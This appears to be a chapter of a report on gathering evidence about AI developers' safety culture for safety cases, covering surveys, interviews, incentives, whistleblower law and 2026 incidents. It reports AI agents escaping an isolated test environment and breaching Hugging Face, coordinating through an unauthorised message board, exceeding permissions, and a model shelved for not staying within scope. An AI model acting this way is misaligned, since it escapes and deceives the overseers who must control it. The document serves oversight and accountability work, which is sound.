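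*Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (Antonsen, 2009) describes a clear case of a safety culture survey failing to reveal serious problems. Staff on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, completed the survey before gas blew out of a well beneath the platform in November 2004. The gas did not ignite, and nobody died. Antonsen compared the survey results, which were favourable, with the investigators' later account, which described serious weaknesses in how people planned work, assessed risk and followed procedures.

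We cannot tell from one platform how often surveys fail like this. Investigators who arrive after a blowout also know the outcome, and they might find similar weaknesses on a platform where nothing had gone wrong. But even if they exaggerated the weaknesses, a reviewer who relied on the survey in autumn 2004 would have had no warning.

There are too few AI developers to find out easily whether surveys work any better for them. In a comparison of 60 nuclear sites, a correlation of about 0.25 between survey scores and performance is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 12 companies, the number that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, the correlation would have to be about 0.58, so a real but moderate link would probably go unnoticed. Survey scores cannot be correlated with catastrophes at all, because none have occurred.

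### Interviews, meetings and traced concerns

A survey can record that an engineer would hesitate, and an interviewer can ask her why. In its guidance on safety culture interviews, ICAO advises interviewers to use the questions to develop a dialogue rather than work through them strictly in order. Questions about events draw out more information than questions about attitudes. If asked to "Tell me about the last alert you weren't sure of", the engineer may mention a senior colleague who leaned over her desk, and the interviewer can then check her account against the log for that night.

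Interviews suit concerns that only a few people know about. Suppose that 10% of staff know of a safety concern that somebody suppressed. If an outsider interviews 20 people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them knows of it is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only half of the staff who know about a problem would tell the interviewer, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 64%, so confidentiality matters a lot. Random selection does too, because a company can easily defeat the method by offering the interviewer 20 volunteers who are happy there.

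Staff also need to know what they are allowed to say. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese press account, the company said they had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and so broken the trust its work depends on. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that the type of information was crucial to judging whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, a researcher interviewed about an incident may now wonder which details could get her fired. A developer that wants useful interviews should give staff written permission to discuss safety matters with the interviewer, and the reviewer should ask to see it.

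An observer at meetings can see how people respond to bad news in front of each other. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists "no bad news" cultures and permanent, relentless rush work among the conditions that precede disasters. It recommends that organisations accept and even reward curmudgeons, people who criticise almost pathologically. The observer can note whether the company has such people, whether the chair answers them or moves on, and whether an objection has ever changed a decision.

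If nobody objects in ten release meetings, people may have no concerns or may be keeping them to themselves. An observer can find out which by asking each person, before a meeting, to write down privately what worries them most about the release. If five of the eight people write that the evaluators ran out of time and nobody mentions it in the meeting, she has seen people withhold a concern.

People behave better when somebody is watching, and a company can hold a frank discussion for an observer after making the real decision in a private chat. The observer should therefore attend meetings at short notice, including in launch week, and compare the time of the decision in the minutes with the time the launch team got the go-ahead.

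A reviewer can also trace concerns from the people who raised them to their outcomes. This evidence is harder to fake, because most of it existed before the reviewer arrived. Suppose the invented developer's staff raised 40 safety concerns last year, and its dashboard shows 38 of them as closed, typically within six days. A reviewer reads all 40 files. In 25 cases, somebody changed something or gave a reasoned reply. Nine files end with the words "owner notified", four were closed without comment on the day the model launched, and two are still open. So the company dealt with only 25 of the 38 concerns it had closed. The reviewer should also ask the people who raised a sample of the concerns whether they ever heard back and whether they would raise a concern again.

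She will miss the concerns that nobody raised unless she also starts from the logs, which record what the agents did and who opened which transcript. An earlier claim was that researchers who see an agent exceed its permissions will report it the same day in at least 9 of every 10 cases. If she finds 50 cases in which a researcher opened a transcript of an agent exceeding its permissions, and only 31 were reported the same day, the rate is 62% and the claim is false. Some of the researchers in the other 19 cases may not have read far enough to notice, so she has to ask them before she blames the culture.

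Staff can manipulate this evidence too. They can raise trivial concerns that are easy to resolve, or settle serious ones in conversations that leave no record. A team that knows about the search may open fewer transcripts. But these tricks take sustained effort from many people, whereas a survey can come out favourable just because each person clicked an answer carelessly. Of the four methods, tracing probably deserves the most weight in a safety case. Surveys and interviews are more useful for deciding where to trace.

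### What outsiders know about AI developers

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice has a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture and gives example indicators of one. In these examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. People who assess risk have the independence and incentives to do so without bias. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. Other indicators concern whistleblowing and retaliation.

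A signatory can choose which of these examples to rely on, and the measure sets no response rate or pass mark for the survey. The hypothetical developer could therefore offer its 90% figure as an indicator of a healthy culture. The indicator about reporting channels is more demanding, because a reviewer can test it by tracing what happened to the reports.

The public knows little about how signatories perform on any of this. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety frameworks and gave eight of the companies 10% or less for risk culture. Nvidia got the highest score, 75%, for commitments that included regular safety drills, interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk, and building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory periodic training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey employees about future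 developments in AI.

Companies earn these scores for written commitments. On a separate criterion, leaders' commitment to managing risk, xAI earned 50% partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". On the criterion for speaking up, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, got 90% partly for promising anonymous reporting channels. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with fewer public commitments may be better run internally than one with more. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to keep those promises. A low score therefore mainly means that the company has published no commitment a reviewer can hold it to.

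The Future of Life Institute, a think-tank that campaigns on AI risk, uses more than documents to grade AI companies. For the edition of its index published in July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on public data and information from the companies themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got an A in any category. The categories include governance and accountability, safety frameworks and information sharing, but none is specifically for safety culture.

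Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. This raises the same problem as the silent 200, because a grader can't tell an unco-operative company with good practices from one with nothing to report. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework did not suit its practice of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. xAI came seventh, although its framework had scored better on risk culture than most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated. The index and the rating cover different things at different times, so they don't contradict each other, but a reviewer could not have predicted one from the other.

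Some outsiders form a view by talking to staff. The blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that this shows in conversation, especially with technical staff. He has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think Anthropic runs things better than its rivals. His impressions come only from the people who happened to talk to him, but they illustrate how a company can have several cultures. A single grade for the whole company can hide the culture of a particular group, such as the night shift.

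### Robinson's essay and the testimony of leavers

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped to draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

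David Robinson argues that people who succeed in Silicon Valley have done so through extreme confidence, so humility does not come naturally to them. This affects safety, he says in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, because such a culture begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI therefore releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when something goes wrong, which it calls iterative deployment. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson told an interviewer that this had worked well for chatbots. He thinks it is no longer good enough for agents that act in the world, because they need far more rigour and redundancy than models did even a few months earlier.

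As evidence, he cites the Hugging Face breach and a later incident, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. He also writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. He wants more expertise from such industries. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

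OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint adds that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses are real and show that the company sometimes slows down. But OpenAI announced the most prominent ones after its agents had caused trouble, so they fit Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise. OpenAI could have rebutted his point about whom it hires by naming a few people, but the published reply does not address it.

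Other people disagreed about iterative deployment. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Miles Brundage, who also used to work at OpenAI, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to shipping products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. A reviewer could test these views by listing the flaws the company knew about before each launch and asking what it learned by launching with them that it could not have learned otherwise.

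Achiam agrees with the core of Robinson's criticism and thinks that practices that worked a year ago can no longer prevent serious incidents. Zvi agrees that the culture is broken, but thinks that even the culture Robinson wants, with redundancy and careful planning, would be insufficient for systems much more intelligent than people.

Some readers attacked the witness. 凤凰网 reports one online demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much equity they held and sold. That is a reasonable request, though a person who still holds shares loses money by damaging the company. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* gives a more careful assessment. It presents Robinson as the kind of narrator its author had been looking for, someone with inside knowledge who does not come from the Silicon Valley world. But it notes that he is not a programmer or data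 scientist, and that anyone who works at a place for three years may absorb its assumptions.

How much should his resignation change a reviewer's mind? Suppose that before reading the essay she thinks it equally likely that a developer's culture is broken or sound. She estimates that in any given year the chance of a senior safety employee resigning and publishing such criticism is 90% if the culture is broken and 30% if it is sound. The resignation then raises her probability that it is broken to

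0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

But in a year of frightening incidents, safety staff may resign from well-run companies too. If she raises the 30% to 80%, the answer is only about 53%. A protest resignation alone is therefore weak evidence at a large company in a bad year, and most of the evidence has to come from the details.

Robinson is a good witness to how rushed the launches were and what went into the reports, because that was his job, but he is a weaker witness to whether engineers deal with alerts at night. One former employee cannot establish how common a problem is, and his account ends on the day he left. But he can contradict a sweeping claim, such as that everyone on the safety staff thinks the company takes enough care.

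Several departing employees are better evidence than one only if they noticed the problem independently. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He wrote this two years before Robinson and worked on a different team, so it is less likely that both were reacting to the same temporary problem. But their accounts do not match exactly, because Robinson thinks the company's approach worked well in the chatbot era, which includes the period Leike criticised. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, so his letter is of little use to a reviewer except as a reason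 to ask him what he meant.

A lack of public complaints is also weak evidence that staff have few concerns. Until 2024, for example, people who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. A developer can get a fairer picture by having an outsider interview a random sample of everyone who left in the past two years, including those who left quietly for a better-paid job.

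The reviewer can then treat former employees' statements as defeaters and check them against records. If a former employee says that launches were rushed, she checks how long the evaluators had with each final model. If he says that managers ignored his concerns, she asks for the concerns he raised while he worked there and traces them like the other 40.

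## Gathering evidence about incentives and the authority to stop

Skilled and candid people who follow a sound process can still drift into danger through steps that each seem reasonable at the time. In January, the hypothetical developer's engineers open every priority alert within five minutes, as the safety case claims. One busy night in March, an engineer takes twelve minutes, and the alert turns out to be false. By May, twelve minutes is normal in launch weeks, and in July the team lead proposes changing the rule to match what people do.

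The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people gradually accept breaches of a safety norm because no disaster has followed them. The engineers and managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. A reviewer therefore can't rule out the same problem at an AI developer by establishing that its staff are honest, and also has to find out what the company rewards and who can stop its work.

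### How careful organisations drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes four mechanisms behind this kind of drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the rockets' seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. The launch had already slipped several times. According to Barkett and colleagues, the resulting pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that people who wanted to wait had to show that flying was unsafe, when previously those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe.

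A reviewer can check the minutes of a developer's release meetings for the same reversal of the burden of proof. If the launch would have gone ahead without anyone presenting evidence, the burden was on the people urging caution.

NASA also took false assurance from past success. Engineers had seen the seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Suppose that each time an engineer ignores a certain kind of alert, there is a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm. The chance that engineers could ignore 50 of these alerts without any harm is

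0.995^50 ≈ 0.78

If ignoring them were perfectly safe, the chance of fifty quiet nights would be 1. Fifty quiet nights are therefore almost as likely if the habit is dangerous as if it is harmless, and it would be a mistake to take much reassurance from them. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats one model's uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe.

Structural secrecy arises because people in different departments see different things, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them systematically. Information about the danger existed but never reached the people with the authority and knowledge to act on it. At an AI developer, the engineers who read agents' transcripts may never meet the executives who approve a release.

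The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, is the main example of eroded oversight. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software that pushed the nose down in rare situations. Over time, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and when the regulator's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

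Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate in AI companies, which define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. But they admit that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and such records exist only after a disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered. If drift is that common, many organisations must drift without a catastrophe, so production pressure at a developer is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. The four mechanisms are more useful as a list of places to look for defeaters.

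### What to ask for

Pay rules can make stopping a run a bad deal for the person who has to do it. Say that a stop costs the hypothetical developer $400,000 in lost computing time and delay, and that a dangerous agent left running would do $100 million of harm. The company should want the engineer to stop the run whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds

400,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.4%

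The engineer has different costs to consider. If a false alarm costs her $20,000 of her bonus, and failing to stop a dangerous agent costs her $50,000, she is better off stopping the run only when the chance exceeds

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 50,000) ≈ 29%

For any alert between 0.4% and 29%, she loses money by doing what the company needs. She may do it anyway, but then the safety case relies on her being conscientious enough to accept the loss.

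A reviewer should ask for the written rules on bonuses and promotion, and for what happened to everyone who delayed or stopped something in the past two years. There won't be many of them. If three people stopped runs and none was promoted, while two in five of their peers were, chance alone would produce that result about one time in five. The reviewer should also read those three people's files to see what reasons managers gave for not promoting them.

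Shares give staff a stake in the launch date too. If an evaluator holds $3 million of her employer's shares and a delay would cut their value by 2%, she loses $60,000 by writing an honest report that causes the delay. The manager who reads her report and the head of safety who could veto the launch also lose money. Equity can therefore be a common cause of failure in safeguards that look separate, and a reviewer should ask whether anyone in the chain has no stake in the launch.

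Exit terms affect what people say after they leave, and perhaps what they dare to say before. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million under its old exit terms by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A reviewer should read the current exit agreement itself, because a summary may leave out an important clause.

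The EU Code of Practice addresses reporting lines by having signatories divide four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing that risk, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. The Code presumes that a signatory has met this measure if, among other things, a board committee or similar independent body handles oversight, and the executive responsible for monitoring doesn't also run research or product development. A reviewer can check both conditions against an organisation chart in an afternoon.

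She should also ask what happens to safety leaders after they leave the role. In 2025 OpenAI said it had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in fresh views, but if an executive whose launch a leader might block also chooses that leader's next job, the leader has a reason to avoid conflict with that executive as the term ends.

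The Code does not specify how much computing power safety work should get, and a budget on paper can be misleading. A company might reserve 10% of its computers for safety work but let product teams borrow them before a launch. Usage logs could then show that safety work got only 3% in the month when evaluators needed the computers most.

Companies' statements about safeguards also need to be checked against logs. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that models inside AI companies may run without much safety testing or the safeguards that public versions have.

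Finally, the developer should name the people who can halt a run or a release, and give the dates they last did so. Barkett and colleagues recommend keeping the authority to halt independent of the authority to ship, so that managers under pressure to launch cannot override it. They also recommend that staff record safety objections formally, and that someone answer each one in writing and escalate it outside the management chain. If a company does this, the reviewer can count how many objections led to a delay.

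### Whistleblower law and the October dismissals

An engineer who cannot get a dangerous run stopped may have to report it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars frontier developers, several of which are based in the state, from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a protected role with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

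Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. These documents are useful evidence for a reviewer. A channel with no reports is as ambiguous as a meeting without objections, so the reviewer should check whether staff raised concerns elsewhere in the same period.

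The protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the law protects reports of catastrophic risk only from employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read this. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue. However, LawAI notes that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't comply with its own published safety framework.

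SB 53 would not protect a contractor on the hypothetical developer's night rota. It also would not protect an employee who reported an agent that might steal data worth $5 million, unless she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. The developer therefore needs its own written policy that protects contractors and covers reports of smaller harms.

Federal law may eventually offer broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers without California's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also cover contractors and former employees. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November 2026, after Grassley tried to fast-track it in September. Anthropic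 has circulated a draft federal bill that would also protect whistleblowers but override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish retaliation. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the case to a news story of 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt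 denies that he was the source of the leak, and all three deny sharing confidential information.

OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers.

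The researchers believe these reasons are a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

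Nobody outside the company can settle this from the public statements. A company that punishes dissent and a company that strictly protects its secrets would both say roughly what OpenAI said. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company enforces less strictly against people who don't criticise it. A reviewer with access could ask to see every investigation from the past two years into mishandled information. OpenAI's account becomes more convincing if staff who had never criticised the company also lost their jobs for similar breaches, and the researchers' account becomes more convincing if those staff got a warning.

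SB 53 may not help much because it does not protect reports made to METR, though it might protect concerns the researchers raised with their own managers. Whoever is right, the dismissals may have frightened other staff. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but a reviewer could check his claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the three months before 1 October and in the three months after.

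### Why costly decisions are stronger evidence than promises

A careless company is almost as likely as a careful one to promise to put safety first, because the promise requires no sacrifice. It is much less likely than a careful one to give up revenue voluntarily. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. The table uses invented figures to show how much three kinds of evidence should change her estimate.

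| What the company does | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Probability that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause if a model looks dangerous | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Makes a costly pause that nobody outside asked for | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Makes the same pause after a public scandal | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The scandal makes the pause weaker evidence, because refusing to pause would now hurt the company too. The reviewer should therefore ask, for each decision on a company's record, whether a careless company would have done the same under public or legal pressure.

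In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that its tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. A careless company would probably have withdrawn it too, since users were publicly mocking it. The decision to launch is more informative than the withdrawal, because a delay would have done the company little harm and it still chose not to wait.

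A careful company might also have launched the update, because the testers' doubts were vague and the measurements were favourable. To judge how OpenAI treats such doubts, a reviewer would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when the measurements are favourable. The best evidence that it keeps this promise would be a launch it delayed for that reason.

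OpenAI gave up more when it paused training in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino notes. Both pauses followed incidents involving its agents, when politicians and the public were watching closely. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggests a commercial motive as well, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and could present themselves as cautious market leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the recent pause in reply.

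A careless company might therefore have paused too, though perhaps for less time. A reviewer could learn more by asking who proposed each pause and who opposed it, what the company required before restarting, and whether the computers stood idle or did other profitable work.

The shelved model is probably better evidence. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, which outsiders might never have heard about if the company had released the model. But the decision came in the same month as the second pause. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and a legal risk, and some careless companies would have held it back for those reasons alone.

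From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company weakened this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also introduced regular reports on risk.

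Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for telling learning from drift. If a company is learning, its policy revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events and become more permissive. Anthropic's revision refers explicitly to competitors, so on this test it looks more like drift. But people who are drifting tend not to notice, and Anthropic changed its policy openly and explained why. The change reveals little about Anthropic's motives, because the promise would have been dropped either by a careless company glad to escape a commitment that might prove expensive or by a careful one that believed pausing alone was harmful. However, a safety case can no longer cite the old promise, and a reviewer should give other companies' untested promises less weight.

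SB 53 makes it slightly more expensive for large developers to break some of their promises. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is at most 0.2% of revenue, which it might pay to launch on time. The law also requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework. This will give reviewers a dated series of revisions to compare with incidents and rivals' launches.

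### Who may stop the run at 3 a.m.

The hypothetical developer's rules let three people intervene in a training run. A reviewer asks each of them what the downsides of intervening would be and when they last did it.

| Person | Power at 3 a.m. | Cost of using it | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Can stop any run without permission | An awkward morning with the run's owner, and perhaps part of her bonus | October, on a test run worth $2,000 |
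| Head of research | Can stop or restart any run | A late model, for which the board will blame him | August, after a hardware fault |
| Head of safety | Can veto a run before it starts, but cannot stop it afterwards | Goodwill from the head of research, who sets her budget | Never |

The defeater about expensive runs remains unresolved because the developer has no evidence that an engineer would stop a run when $400,000 was at stake.

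The table also shows that the engineer can stop a run at 3:00 and the head of research can restart it at 3:10, before anyone has examined the agent. The claim that the engineer will stop the agent within 30 minutes would still be true, so the developer should add a claim about restarts, such as "From January to June, if an engineer stops a run over a priority alert, the run will not restart until the incident lead, who has no responsibility for its schedule, has recorded in writing why it is safe."

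A record in which every stop was justified would be a bad sign. If engineers stop runs whenever an alert has at least a 5% chance of being genuine, as many as 19 of every 20 stops will be false alarms. Twenty stops would cost the developer $8 million, far less than the $100 million of harm it would expect them to prevent. If its engineers stopped only three runs last year and were right each time, they are probably waiting until they are almost certain that an alert is genuine. A limit on false alarms is still sensible, but it should take these figures into account.

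The developer can get better evidence by ordering an unannounced drill on a real, expensive run and accepting the cost. Paying for the drill is itself some evidence that the managers mean what the handbook says. The developer could also have a manager thank each engineer who stops a run, and do so before anybody knows whether the alert was genuine, so that the thanks do not depend on luck.

### Whether competition defeats good incentives

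A critic may argue that a developer can't keep rewarding caution, because it will launch later, earn less, and lose investors and researchers to its rivals. It would then have to copy them or fall so far behind that its caution no longer matters. Barkett and colleagues think the competitive pressure on AI companies, intensified by rivalry between the United States and China, has few precedents outside wartime. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it weakened its promise to pause.

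Competitive pressure is a much stronger argument against long pauses than against short ones. If each false alarm stops a run for four hours, 20 of them delay a 90-day run by a little over three days. Few companies will lose a market over three days, so competition is a poor reason to penalise the on-call engineer for a false alarm. A safety case that depends on the company's willingness to pause for six months needs much better evidence. Carelessness can also cause delays, as OpenAI found when its agents' behaviour led it to pause training twice.

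Companies could also slow down together. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. ABC News reports that OpenAI's representatives said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing. These were only statements, and each company would gain if it kept its pace while the others slowed down. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, which made a binding agreement less likely.

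A law that applied to every developer would answer the critic more fully, at least within one country. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let a US federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. A cautious company would no longer lose ground to American rivals, because they would face the same limits. But the Act was only a discussion draft in December 2026, most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, and it would not bind developers in China.

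Until such a law exists, the writer of a safety case should list competition as a defeater for any claim that depends on the company accepting a long delay. She can also name the events that would require managers to re-examine the claim, such as a rival's launch of a stronger model or a new funding round. After such an event, the reviewer can check whether the engineers on the night rota still stop runs as readily as they did the month before.

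## Using incidents and near misses as evidence

An incident tests a safety case under conditions nobody arranged. If one of the hypothetical developer's agents leaves its sandbox on a Saturday night, the engineer on call has no reason to suspect a drill, so her messages record how she really works. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can be just as informative, and companies have many more of them.

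The reviewer first reconstructs the timeline and works out who knew what at each point. She then looks for the safety case claim that turned out to be false, and asks whether the company's fix removed the cause or only the symptom. Three cases from 2026 show how much of this an outsider can do from published accounts.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in those tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is mostly about the agents, but it gives enough dates to trace what the staff did and when.

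| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July response were still unaware of the board in early July. |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
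| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. | They took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | The weaknesses they knew about were closed. | OpenAI restarted the evaluations. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
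| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face. It went public on 21 July. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June belongs to the second group. Responders investigated it and correctly identified its source two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but let the run continue. One team therefore knew about the message board in May and the responders knew about it in June, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it in July.

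Suppose OpenAI had been relying on the hypothetical developer's five claims about alerts. The events of 27 June are consistent with the first, that alerts reach a person. The second, that the person can judge them, looks false. The third, that the person will report what she sees, is doubtful because the sighting in May never reached the people who needed it. The technical report is unclear about the fourth, which concerns the authority to stop a run. On-call staff "advised" against stopping, but it is unclear who would have made the decision if they had advised stopping. The report contains nothing about the fifth, which concerns whether the company penalises people who stop runs.

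The decision of 27 June could have been a fault of competence or of culture. The responders may not have understood what it meant for agents to be co-operating without permission, or they may have understood but got used to strange behaviour in hacking tests, where agents are supposed to break into things. A reviewer with access could read the ticket from that day and look at how staff had closed similar alerts in the previous month. She could also give the ticket to engineers from another company without telling them what happened next.

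The published accounts do not show whether incentives played a part. The restart came within two days of a serious compromise, as one would expect from either a team under time pressure or one that sincerely thought it had fixed the problem.

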